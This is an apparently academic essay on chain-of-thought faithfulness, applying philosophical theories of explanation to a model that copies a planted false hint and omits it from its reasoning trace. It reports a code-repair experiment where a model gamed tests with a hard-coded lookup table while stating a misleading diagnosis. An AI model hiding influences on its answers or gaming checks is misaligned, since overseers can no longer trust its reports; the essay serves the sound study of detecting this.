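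The seventh defect can occur even when every sentence is true. If the hint had given the correct sum and the model had copied it, the trace would contain no mistakes, but readers would still be wrong about where the sum came from. The defect also helps distinguish omitting the hint from omitting the matrix multiplications. Few readers believe the model worked without the multiplications, so omitting them leaves few false beliefs in place.

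The faults in the first two items are easy to confuse. It may help to picture each way the model could have come to answer 32 as a point on a map. A statement about the causes marks off a region. The statement is false if the actual history lies outside that region, weak if the region is very large, and what Lewis calls "unduly disjunctive" if the region consists of patches that are far apart.

"I added the sides and forgot to carry" is quite specific but false. "The prompt influenced my total" is true but weak. "Either I copied the total from the prompt, or my training data contained this problem with a wrong answer" is true and fairly specific, but the two possibilities have little in common. A user could fix the first by deleting a line from the prompt, while the developer would have to fix the second. Adding detail to both possibilities would make the explanation more specific without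 making them more alike.

It would be a mistake to merge these faults into a single faithfulness score for a trace. Lewis remarks that it is probably a bad idea to define one virtue that combines closeness to the truth with amount of information, because it's hard to say whether being specific is a merit in a false statement.

### Why every answer is partial

Every question has a maximal true answer, to which nothing can be added without error or irrelevance. People can sometimes give it, as when they answer "Who committed the murder?" with "Professor Plum". But someone who asks who Bob Hawke is doesn't expect the definitive biography of the Australian politician. Lewis thinks why-questions are like the question about Hawke, in that all feasible answers are partial. Some are more partial than others, and there is "only a fuzzy line between enough and not enough".

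Hempel compared a vague causal statement to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. The note may help you find the treasure, but until you do, you have nothing. Lewis replies that the treasure is more like coins scattered over the sea floor by a shipwreck. Nobody will ever find them all, but each coin is worth having and may help locate others. A full covering-law argument completes only a set of causes that are jointly sufficient for the event. Lewis sees nothing special in that, since other explanations complete other sets, such as a set of seventeen causes or one that goes back to the nineteenth century.

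On Lewis's account, no reasoning trace is simply complete or incomplete. No trace gives the maximal answer, and nearly every trace gives some explanatory information, so a useful threshold for completeness must lie between the two, and somebody has to choose it for a purpose. The "critical" causes that Barez and colleagues require would also have to be critical for some purpose.

Some questions about an explanation still have yes-or-no answers. Whether a statement about the causes is true does not depend on how much the reader wants to know. A researcher can also check whether a trace mentions a particular cause, such as the hint. A trace that passes this check may still be incomplete, since it might omit another influence that the reader would care about just as much. The line between enough information and too little is fuzzy, but there are clear cases on both sides. The six steps, for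 example, are not enough for someone who asks where 32 came from.

An explanation can be improved by adding information about what would have happened under other conditions, as well as by adding causes. In his 2014 article, Skow imagines a stove that heats water to 80 degrees Celsius because its knob is turned halfway. We would understand the temperature better if we also knew what it would be at every other setting. Lewis's causal history contains only what actually happened, so Skow adds information about alternatives as a separate kind of explanatory information. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that Lewis gives no adequate account of what makes one explanation deeper than another. On their view, depth comes from showing how the outcome would vary as other things changed. A trace that included the fact that the model would have copied any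 total in that line would be deeper, in this sense, than one that included only the copying of 32.

### The grandmother and the training data

Lewis's account also seems to count far too much as explanatory. The causal history of the crash includes the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother and the availability of petrol. Training is likewise a remote cause of the answer 32, since without it the parameters would still have their random starting values and the model would produce gibberish. The history of that answer also includes the grandmothers of the people who wrote the training texts. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations* argues that if the Big Bang is part of every causal history, mentioning it partly explains every event. The article presents this as a problem even for its own stricter definition, which requires a partial explanation to specify part of the history.

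By Lewis's definition, a particular training text may not be a cause of the model's answer, even though the collection as a whole is. Removing one geometry worksheet from millions of documents, for example, would probably have changed the chance of the answer very little.

Lewis accepts that the grandmother's birth is a cause, and argues that this does no harm. If three people name the tyre, the drink and the driver's bad upbringing as "the" cause of the crash, he thinks they disagree about which part of the causal history is most salient for some inquiry, not about what the history contains. One person may be looking for the most remarkable part, another for the part that someone could put right or be blamed for, and another for the least obvious part that anyone could discover. Some parts, such as the grandmother's birth, aren't salient in any likely inquiry but still belong to the history.

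So the same cause can be worth mentioning in one inquiry and not in another. A user who can edit the prompt but not the model will want to know about the hint. A developer may already know about the hint and want to find out whether training rewarded the model for agreeing with its users, because that is the part of the training history the developer would need to correct.

Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* uses an example from Larry Wright in which a candle falls on a curtain and the house burns down. If the owners knew the candle tended to fall and had treated the curtain with fire retardant for that reason, a detailed account of the fall would tell them little. They would learn more from hearing that a recent cleaning had worn the retardant away. Similarly, if a user had told the model to ignore any totals in the prompt, "I copied the total" would be less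 informative than an account of why the instruction failed.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) tries to derive this kind of selection from how people talk to each other. It assumes little more than that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, and argues that several features earlier formal theories had to build in then emerge from the dynamics of conversation. If the proposal works, Lewis was right to keep selection out of his definition of explanation.

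Salience explains why nobody minds when a trace leaves out remote causes, such as the ancestors of the people who wrote the training texts. Salience alone doesn't set a standard for completeness, because which causes are salient depends on what someone is asking. It also doesn't help readers who have never seen the hint and so don't know to ask about it.

Lewis's mention of the least obvious discoverable part suggests a way round this. A reader can ask for any influence on the answer that someone who had seen only the triangle problem would not expect. The trace would then have to mention the hint, but a training text only if that text had an unusual effect on the answer. It could leave out the matrix multiplications and the general fact of training. This standard would work for many readers, but it comes from the reader's request, and there is no reason in the causal history itself to prefer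 it to the developer's question about training.

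## How the question asked decides what may be omitted

A user and a developer may both ask why the model answered 32 but have different alternatives in mind. The user wants to hear about the hint and wonders why the answer wasn't 30. The developer may wonder why this model copied the total when an earlier version did not, and so wants to hear about training. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil, and they call an answer to "why this rather than that?" a contrastive explanation. A foil gives us a reason to leave out some of the true causes, which a causal history alone does not.

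### What the alternatives have in common

The answer to a contrastive question should give only what distinguishes the actual causal history from the one the alternative would have had. Lewis illustrates this with his 1979 trip to Melbourne. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, the answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would be the wrong answer because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the other places.

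Stressing a word can have the same effect. If someone asks why Lewis *flew* to Brisbane, the answer is that he had too little time to take the train, and it can omit his reasons for going there.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses foils to explain why people give different explanations of the same event. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stores explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Both can be right because they are answering different questions.

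### Two invitations

Lipton reads Lewis as saying that we explain why E happened rather than F by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F if F had happened. Lipton objects that this test counts too many causes as explanatory. Suppose Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis, and he went to Monash. The Monash invitation was a cause of his going there and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes the test. But it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, since he had an invitation from each.

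Applying the test to invitations in general doesn't help. Suppose Lewis goes only where he is invited, and only Monash invited him. An invitation would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so the revised test rejects a good explanation of why he went to Monash instead.

Suppose one line of a prompt gives the total as 32 and another gives it as 30. A trace that ends "I took 32 from the prompt" passes Lewis's test, because it cites a cause of the answer 32 that would not have been a cause of the answer 30. But it doesn't explain why the model answered 32 rather than 30. To explain that, the trace would have to include whatever made the model follow the first line rather than the second, such as a note that the first line came from a teacher.

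Lipton's replacement is the difference condition. We explain why P happened rather than Q by naming a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" in the history of not-Q. Lyons (2006) quotes the condition's final wording in a review of Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* that has the same title as the book.

Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* applies the condition to paresis, a form of partial paralysis that syphilis can cause. Smith has paresis, but Jones and Doe do not. If Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. Here P is Smith's paresis, Q is Jones's, and the missing event is syphilis in Jones. If Doe also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis can't explain why he rather than Doe has paresis, even though it caused his paresis. The condition also gives the right result for the two invitations, because Oxford's invitation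 corresponds to the one from Monash.

Lipton doesn't define a "corresponding" event, though Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is obviously not the absence that matters for Oxford. His condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones. When a field deflects a particle, there is only one particle, and the foil is the straight line it would otherwise have followed. A planted hint is similar, because the foil is the answer the model would have given without it.

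Lipton suggests adding a counterfactual for such cases. We hold fixed whatever the actual case shares with the foil and ask what else would have been different. He only sketches this version, but it seems the best one to apply to traces. It still gives the right answer about the two invitations and also covers a single run of a model.

He adds that Jones is a stand-in for the ideal comparison, Smith as he would have been without paresis, which nobody can observe. Researchers can come much closer to this ideal with a language model. They can delete the hint, run the same parameters on the rest of the prompt with the same seed, and see what the model answers.

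### The space of alternatives

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued that every explanation presupposes a space of alternatives. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells his best-known example, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks and Sutton replies that that is where the money is. The story is apocryphal, as *50 words for snow* points out. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His answer takes it for granted that he was going to rob something.

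A reasoning trace can fail to answer a reader's question in the same way. The six steps of geometry distinguish one total from those that other calculations would have produced, which presupposes that the model calculated. A reader who doubts this is considering a wider set of alternatives, including that the model copied the total. Bas van Fraassen based his theory of explanation on such sets of alternatives, which he called contrast classes.

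The number of alternatives matters too. "Why 30 rather than not 30?" covers every other number, a refusal and a power cut, and one can hardly say what would have been different in all those cases. A specific foil names only one way the event might have failed to happen, which Lipton, borrowing Garfinkel's term, calls a "limited negation".

Garfinkel's other example concerns a rabbit that a fox has eaten. We could explain the rabbit's death by where that fox was shortly beforehand, or by the large number of foxes in the area. As Lipton describes the case, another fox would probably have caught the rabbit if this one hadn't, so the number of foxes made the difference between life and death. The random draw in a hinted run resembles the fox that ate the rabbit, since most other draws would also have produced 32. Lipton admits that we often treat the actual fox as part of the explanation, and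 suggests that its movements may explain how the rabbit died rather than why.

### Why 30?

Suppose first that the prompt contains no hint and the model answers 30. What the trace may leave out differs for each of three foils.

Suppose the question is why the model answered 30 rather than 32. The obvious way to reach 32 is to find the hypotenuse correctly and then make a mistake in the last addition. In that case, the routes to 30 and 32 both include the correct use of Pythagoras' theorem, the recall of 144, how multiplications generally go and the training, and they differ only in the addition. If step 6 shows the addition, none of the six omissions is a fault.

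However, a model could also reach 32 by misremembering 12 squared as 200, which would give c² = 225, a hypotenuse of 15 and a perimeter of 32. Compared with that history, the recall of 144 accounts for the whole difference in the answer, so leaving it out would be a fault. A number alone is therefore not always a precise enough foil, and we may also need to know how the model would have arrived at it.

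If the foil is an actual run in which a prompt with a hint led to 32, the relevant difference is that this prompt had no hint. An absence can explain an outcome, as when Lipton says he is eating his campfire meal with a stick because he forgot to pack a spoon. But a trace doesn't need to include the fact that there was no hint unless the reader has some reason to suspect one.

Suppose the question is why the model answered 30 rather than 17. A model that added only the legs, 5 and 12, would answer 17, whereas this model also found the length of the third side and included it. If it used Pythagoras' theorem to do so, omitting that step from the trace becomes a fault. Strictly, the trace should report that the model applied the theorem, since the theorem itself is not a cause. If the model instead recognised 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides, the trace should report that.

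It is less clear whether the trace must include the recall of 144. The recall would not have happened in a history that led to the answer 17, so it seems to satisfy the difference condition. But if the model had recalled the wrong number, it would have given a wrong total other than 17. Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences. Here it seems reasonable to let the trace omit the recall, because changing it would not have led to the foil.

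The question of why the model answered 30 rather than giving no answer also needs narrowing. If the alternative is a refusal, the explanation can omit the geometry and cite training, which made the model inclined to answer school problems. One sentence about that would be enough, with no list of training texts. If the alternative is a computer failure, the explanation should say that the multiplications ran to the end. Of these questions, this is the only one for which leaving out the multiplications entirely is a fault, and even here the explanation can omit the individual operations.

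The random draw hardly matters to any of the three questions if 30 was almost certain from the start.

### Why 32?

Suppose the false hint is restored and the model copies it. If someone asks why the model answered 32 rather than the 30 it would have given without the hint, the trace must mention the hint, because the hint made the difference. It can omit the theorem, the recall of 144, the multiplications and the general fact that the model was trained. A trace that sets out five correct steps but omits the hint gives only what would have been the same without it.

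Lipton shows why this matters in practice with the example of his car, which is belching black smoke. A full deductive explanation of the smoke may be of little use to him, because many of its causes also make the car run, and removing one of them might just stop the engine. To fix the car, he needs to know what separates its present state from the one in which it runs without smoke. Similarly, stopping the matrix multiplications would prevent the answer 32 along with every other answer, whereas deleting the hint would change the answer to 30.

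If we compare two runs on the same hinted prompt, one that gave 32 and one that gave 30, the hint is present in both, as syphilis is present in both Smith and Doe. Lipton's condition then excludes the hint and leaves only the random draw. For the hint to be the explanation, we have to choose the run without the hint as the foil.

Like Railton, Lewis holds that nobody can explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another, because both outcomes would have had exactly the same causal history. This claim seems too strong given his own definition of a cause, under which the hint is part of the causal history of the answer 32 but not of the answer 30. Even if the draw were truly random, the hint could still distinguish the two answers' causal histories on his account, though it would not guarantee either answer.

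Other foils change what the trace may omit. If someone asks why the model answered 32 rather than 17, and without the hint it would have added only the legs, the hint again makes the difference. The trace may now omit Pythagoras' theorem, unless the model needed to find 13 before it could match the line in the prompt to its own sum. If someone asks why the model answered 32 rather than refusing, training makes the difference and the trace may omit the hint. So under a contrastive standard, omitting the hint is a fault only relative to certain foils, though these include the one that most readers of a wrong answer would choose.

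### When nobody has chosen a foil

These results depend on knowing the foil, but a model usually writes its trace before any reader has chosen one, and it can't simply infer the foil from the request. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) considers the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the implicit contrast is with North Korea in 1951, a good answer is that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. Someone asking why the United States dropped the bomb instead of invading would learn little from that answer. Likewise, a pupil, a teacher and a developer may all read a trace for the triangle, and the model can't tell from the words "work step by step" which of them to answer.

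Some why-questions may have no foil at all. Gijsbers discusses an example from Paul Humphreys, in which someone asks why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. Philosophers who think all explanation is contrastive can say that the foil is its not burning green. David-Hillel Ruben called this kind of addition a "tedious pleonasm". Gijsbers agrees that it adds nothing, but he asks what someone who rejects every narrower foil could want. Such a person would seem to want everything that made a difference to the event, and that would require Railton's entire ideal text.

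Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation that nobody ever gives. He supports this with an example from Lipton, who went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also playing. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Similarly, a tendency to rely on totals in the prompt may explain why the model gave 32 rather than 30, but not why it answered at all.

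This reconciliation seems right, and it makes non-contrastive questions less of a problem. A literal response to "Explain your answer" would run to trillions of lines. Hardly any reader would want that, so most readers must have some contrast in mind, even if they couldn't state it.

Gijsbers argues that even a contrastive question has no full answer. He imagines seeing his colleague Peter fall past his office window and asking why Peter isn't safely inside. Peter jumped, he was suicidal, he hadn't seen a psychiatrist, and he had distrusted doctors ever since they amputated the wrong leg. Each of these facts made a difference, and the list goes on. If we asked why the model answered 32 rather than 30, the list would include the hint, the model's tendency to rely on such hints, the training that produced the tendency and the person who typed the hint. A foil removes the causes that both histories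 share, but it does not rank those that remain.

Gijsbers suggests that a question might have a full answer if it also limited the cause, as in "How did the hint, rather than its absence, lead to 32 rather than 30?" Researchers ask something close to this in a hint test, where they know about the hint because they planted it. Ordinary readers can't ask it because they don't know which factor to ask about. As Gijsbers says of Peter, if we did know, we would normally ask a factual question instead.

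### Choosing a foil in advance

One proposal is to give the model a default set of foils for each kind of task and require its trace to explain why it gave its answer rather than each of them. For a school problem, the set might contain the results of common mistakes, such as 17, and the correct answer if the model gave a different one. Khalifa suggests in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* that a research community's current projects and accepted theories help determine which contrasts are worth explaining. Mathematics teachers could likewise choose the foils for geometry, and doctors the foils for diagnoses.

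A default set of alternatives would make traces easier to compare, but it can cover only those its designers thought of. It also fails where readers most need it, when the model's answer is wrong. A model that wrote 32 when the correct answer was 30 probably could not identify 30 as correct, so it can't be relied on to explain why it wrote 32 rather than 30.

A more promising rule requires the trace to disclose whatever made the answer differ from the one the model would otherwise have given. The rule doesn't require anyone to name that other answer in advance, but someone has to decide what "otherwise" means, since different leg lengths would also have changed the answer. For most users, the natural baseline is the model's response to the bare problem, which includes the leg lengths but not the hint. A particle's straight path is the baseline for its deflection in the same way. A developer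 might instead use an earlier version of the model as the baseline, and the trace would then have to report a change in training.

This rule makes the requirement to report unexpected influences more precise, and researchers can test whether a trace satisfies it. They run the model on the bare problem many times, compare the answers with those it gives to the full prompt, and check whether the trace explains any change. The model can't make this comparison while writing a single trace, but a separate program could make it and add the result for the reader.

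If two lines in the prompt both give the total as 32, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, so a program that removed one line at a time would wrongly count both as irrelevant. To detect their effect, it would have to remove them together.

The rule also misses a hint that happens to be right. Suppose the prompt gives the total as 30, and the model copies it but would have answered 30 anyway. The answer is the same with or without the hint, just as the rabbit would still have been caught by another fox. But a teacher who wants to know whether the model can solve the next triangle without help would want to know that it copied the total.

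The triangle's area in square centimetres is 5 × 12 ÷ 2, which is also 30, so a model that worked out the area by mistake would give the right number for the perimeter. The reader could expose the mistake only with a foil for the method, not for the answer, by asking why the model added the sides rather than halving the product of the legs.

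## Which causes are relevant enough to mention

A contrastive standard needs a foil, which many readers never state. Some philosophers have looked for a test of relevance that depends only on what is being explained and how it came about. A trace could then leave out any cause that failed the test, regardless of who was reading.

### True facts that explain nothing

An example from Henry Kyburg, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resembles the case of the man who takes birth control pills. A witch puts a hex on some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt would, but the hex is irrelevant to why it dissolves. Salmon commented that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

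A trace could include an irrelevant detail like the hex. Suppose the prompt mentions that the triangle is drawn in blue ink, and the trace states that every blue right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. That is true, and the answer follows from it, but a reader might conclude that the colour affected the model's answer.

We can trace an event's causes from start to finish and still not know which of their features explain it. In the account Salmon developed in the 1980s, we explain an event by following the causal processes that led to it. A causal process is one that can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. Christopher Hitchcock objected with an example from billiards. The cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which strikes the eight ball and passes on some of the chalk and some of its momentum. The same process transmits both, but only the momentum explains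 how the eight ball moves.

The word "blue" in the prompt is like the chalk. It goes through the same matrix multiplications as the hint, and both affect the numbers from which the model computes its answer. A researcher who traced every number from prompt to answer would find effects of both and still not know which one mattered.

### Statistical relevance and screening off

Salmon's earlier model, from 1971, was designed to detect exactly this kind of irrelevance. Within a class A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

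P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Birth control pills change a woman's probability of pregnancy, but a man's is 0 with or without them, so the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't get pregnant. Similarly, if a model answers 32 equally often whether or not the prompt mentions blue ink, the ink is irrelevant to that answer.

To explain an outcome in this model, we give its probability in the class as a whole, divide the class into groups by every relevant factor, and give the probability in each group. We then say which group the case belongs to. The groups must be narrow enough that no further factor would change the probability within any of them.

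A factor's relevance can disappear once we know something else. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely. But if B is the barometer's reading, S the storm and A the atmospheric pressure, then

P(S | A and B) = P(S | A)

The pressure screens off the reading from the storm, but the reading doesn't screen off the pressure, because P(S | A and B) ≠ P(S | B). Salmon hoped to use this difference to distinguish causes from symptoms.

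Different causal structures can produce the same statistical pattern. If the barometer's reading changed the pressure, and the pressure then caused the storm, the pressure would still screen off the reading, even though the reading would now be a cause of the storm. So when one factor screens off another, the second may be either a symptom or a cause that works through the first. Salmon conceded in 1997 that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance. According to the encyclopedia, even the two together may not always determine which causes were at work.

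### Completeness as information flow

*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which appeared in May 2026, bases its definition of a complete trace on screening off. It has a forerunner in the work of James Greeno, who proposed around 1970 to judge statistical theories by how much information they transmit. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, points out that Greeno's method evaluates whole theories, not explanations of particular facts. The newer definition applies to traces. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, a trace is complete if

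I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much the prompt would reduce the uncertainty about the answer of someone who already had the trace. Written out, it is

I(P; A | C) = Σ P(p, c, a) log [P(a | p, c) / P(a | c)]

where the sum runs over all combinations of prompt, trace and answer. If the trace screens off the prompt from the answer, the two probabilities in the brackets are always equal, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

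Nobody can add up all possible prompts, so the researchers estimate the quantity in two ways. The first compares the model's answer probabilities before and after they block the answer's direct access to the prompt. The second measures the answer's sensitivity to tiny changes in the prompt's tokens, as a share of its sensitivity to all tokens. They rely mainly on the second method because the first becomes erratic when the model assigns its answer a probability close to 1.

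They checked their measures on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using only cases in which a planted hint changed the model's answer. Four large language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it rests on a single comparison between two models.

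The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train small models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, an arithmetic problem came with the line "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. The researchers tried four changes to the training, including CoT Gradient, in which only the trace's tokens directly affect the parameter updates. All four made the guessed number appear in the trace much more often.

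In a third experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient didn't make the model follow wrong hints less often. But when the model did follow one, the hint's value appeared in about 90% of its traces. Under ordinary training, both this rate and the rate of explicit acknowledgement fell.

A trace may contain the hint's value without showing that it came from a hint. In the arithmetic task, the researchers count a hint as mentioned if its number appears anywhere in the trace, so "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" counts as mentioning the hint.

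### How one line can hide the hint

The following probabilities are invented. Half of the prompts contain the false hint. The model writes "the sum is 32" in its trace in 90% of the runs with the hint and 2% of the runs without it, and otherwise writes "the sum is 30". Its answer then matches the sum in the trace 99% of the time, whether or not there was a hint. The hint makes a large difference to the answer:

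P(32 | hint) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

P(32 | no hint) = 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.030

For someone who has read "the sum is 32", it makes none:

P(32 | hint, trace gives 32) = P(32 | trace gives 32) = 0.99

Before we read the trace, learning whether the prompt contained the hint would give us about 0.65 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1. After we read it, learning this would give us no more information about the answer, because the line "the sum is 32" screens off the hint. The trace is therefore complete by this definition, even though it never mentions the hint.

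Suppose instead that the trace stops at "c = 13 cm" and the model adds the sides without writing anything down. The hint would then still change the probability of 32 from 3% to 89%, so the trace would be incomplete. Adding the line "the sum is 32" would make it complete, but the reader still couldn't tell where the 32 came from. The hint would now affect the answer through a written step, and screening off can't distinguish such a cause from the blue ink.

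The definition has some value here because a reader who sees the wrong sum can catch the error, which would be harder if the trace gave 30 and the model answered 32. But the definition covers only what the answer depended on, not why the model wrote the steps.

A trace can also meet the completeness condition trivially. If it consists only of "32", the prompt adds no information about the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that the condition can be met in a degenerate way when the answers are uninformative. It therefore adds sufficiency, which requires that the trace leave little uncertainty about the answer, and necessity, which requires that changing the trace change the answer. Together, these exclude a model that answers at random and one that gives the same answer whatever it writes in the trace. They don't exclude the trace "32", because it leaves no uncertainty about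 the answer and the model will probably answer "30" if somebody changes the trace to "30". The invented example also meets both conditions.

This worry also arises in practice, as the code-repair experiment in the same paper shows. A model had to fix a faulty program but could earn its reward by listing the right outputs for the visible tests in a lookup table. The researchers counted the trick as disclosed if the trace also contained the table. In one printed trace, the model attributes the fault to misread dimensions and wrong ranges, says it will correct the program, and then writes out the table. The trick is visible in that trace, but it is also visible in the answer, and the stated diagnosis is still misleading. The researchers also asked a language model to judge whether traces explicitly revealed the trick. This is a better check, and it gave much the same comparison between training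 methods. They describe their measures as complementary evidence of faithfulness, not complete measurements of it.

A natural fix is to explain the written step too. The prompt has to have some influence on the steps, since a good solution depends on the lengths of the legs it gives. We therefore need experiments to find out which parts of the prompt influenced which steps.

### Woodward's intervention test

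James Woodward defines causes in terms of possible experiments. On his theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*). An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. By this definition, the pills don't cause Mr Jones to avoid pregnancy, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

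To test whether the hint was relevant, we could change the total in that line from 32 to 40, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If it now writes "the sum is 40" and answers 40, the hint was relevant to both the step and the answer, even though the step screens off the hint from the answer. If we change the ink from blue to red and the step and answer stay the same, the ink was irrelevant.

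The manipulation must affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. Hitchcock and Woodward mention watering a plant with a high-pressure hose, which is a poor test of how water affects growth because the jet damages the plant. If the line in the prompt is "My teacher says the total is 32", deleting it removes the mention of the teacher as well as the number. Changing only the number is a better test of whether the model copied it.

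An explanation in this theory also needs a generalisation that shows how the outcome would vary, such as "the model gives whatever total the prompt states". This needn't hold for every number, but Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that it should hold for values close to the actual one. If the model copied 32 and 47 but ignored every total in between, the generalisation would not meet this condition. A trace that said "I used the total in the prompt" would therefore be more informative if it also stated any limits, for instance that the model would have rejected a total of 500.

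Woodward's test is a good way to establish that the hint mattered. But the parameters, the training and the random number also pass the test, because some change to each of them would have changed the answer. The test shows that the trace can leave out the ink, but it doesn't settle whether the trace can leave out most of the other things it omits.

### Strevens's deletion procedure

Michael Strevens starts from everything that influenced an event and removes whatever wasn't needed to produce it. In *Mackie Remixed* (2007), he develops this method from J. L. Mackie's theory that a cause is a non-redundant part of a set of true conditions sufficient for the effect. One of his examples is a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it.

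The first step is to collect true statements that together entail the explanandum, each describing something that causally influenced it. The causal condition is needed because statements can entail the explanandum without describing anything that influenced it. Suppose horns sound at the same moment on both sides of the Bosphorus, and the troops on each side assemble when they hear their own. We can deduce from the sounding of the European horn that the Asian troops assemble, but its sound never reaches them. Similarly, steps that a model would have written whatever its answer was did not influence the answer, even if we can deduce the answer from them.

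Next, we delete every statement that the entailment doesn't need. Deleting a statement leaves open whether it is true. If we delete the strength of gravity from the account of the jar, the account allows for gravity strong enough to bring the ball down early. It then no longer entails that the jar breaks, so we keep the statement about gravity. We delete the hex from the account of the salt, because the remaining statements still entail that the salt dissolves.

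Then we make the remaining statements as abstract as we can, provided they still entail that the jar broke. The cannonball weighed 2 kg, but any weight between 1 and 10 kg would have broken the jar, so we say only that its weight was in that range.

Finally, we stop removing detail before the account turns into a list of unlike alternatives. "Either a rock hit the window or a sonic boom did" may entail that the window broke, but Strevens doesn't accept it as an explanation. He requires that the different ways an account could be true be physically similar, a condition he calls cohesion.

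To try the procedure on the answer 32, suppose the following statements are true of one run:

1. The prompt politely asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm.
2. It also contained a line giving the sum of 5, 12 and 13 cm as 32 cm.
3. The model recalled that 12 squared is 144 and worked out that the hypotenuse was 13 cm.
4. It then carried out certain matrix multiplications, which gave "32" a probability of 0.9.
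5. The random number was 0.41, and the program writes "32" if the number is below 0.9.

The politeness can be left out first. If the model had to know all three sides before it could match them to the line in the prompt, it matters that the model had reached 13, but not how, so its recall of 144 and use of Pythagoras' theorem can also be left out. If it would have copied any total in the prompt, all of statement 3 can be left out.

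We can then replace the particular multiplications with the model's tendency to copy a total that fits the sum it needs, and replace 0.41 with "below 0.9". This leaves the facts that the prompt gave the sum as 32, that the model had the three sides and usually copies such totals, and that the draw was not one of the exceptions. We could weaken this further to "either the prompt gave the sum as 32, or the model recalled 12 squared as 200". That would still entail the answer, given suitable background conditions, but the two alternatives have too little in common.

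The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Depth*, the 2008 book in which Strevens sets out his full theory, explains that he counts the end product as a complete explanation. A trace gets closer to Railton's ideal as it conveys more of the ideal text, but it can get closer to Strevens's by losing a sentence. Strevens's standard seems much nearer to what readers want from a trace.

An event can have several complete explanations, however, depending on which true statements we start from. If we start with the training, we can explain why the model copies totals, so training is relevant, though a trace that begins with the prompt is complete without it. We could also start with step 6: "The model had written that the sum was 32, and it repeats the last sum it has written." This entails the answer, and would no longer do so if we removed either part. So this procedure, too, can count a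 trace as complete when it doesn't show why the model wrote a step. To prevent that, we have to require the account to start from the prompt, or ask for an explanation of step 6 itself. Strevens's theory permits either choice without requiring one over the other.

Another criticism, made in the review, is that Strevens only hints at how to measure generality, cohesion and accuracy, or how to trade one against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Angela Potochnik's objection that biologists use the same equations for very different predators and prey without thinking the explanation shallow. Strevens replies that scientists can treat the underlying details as part of a framework that they take for granted in the explanation. Cohesion is hard to measure in language models too. Copying "32" and copying "thirty-two" look like one process to a reader, but there is no agreed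 way to decide whether the computations are similar enough to count as one.

### When the model knew the answer and was also given it

Suppose the hint is correct and the model would have answered 30 without it. If the model copied 30 and never added the sides, its ability to add was only a backup. Strevens describes a similar case, in which the sultan's mother stands ready to break the jar with her own ball if the prince misses. The prince's throw still counts as a cause, because a set of true conditions that doesn't mention her entails that the jar breaks, and no longer does if his throw is removed. She doesn't count, because no set of true conditions includes her ball hitting the jar. Likewise, the copying explains the model's answer, and a trace that reports an addition is false.

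Salmon's model may miss the influence of such a hint, and so may any test that only deletes it, because the language model may be equally likely to answer 30 with or without the hint. Changing the hint to 40 would reveal its influence if the language model then answered 40. It is therefore worth changing a hint's value in hint tests as well as removing the hint.

The case is harder when the model both copied the total and added the sides, and either alone would have been enough. Andreas and Guenther (2022) discuss the equation e = c ∨ a, in which e happens if c or a does. One standard solution counts c as a cause because e depends on c once an intervention switches a off, though they prefer their own. Researchers could apply the standard solution by disabling the addition and checking whether the answer then depends on the hint.

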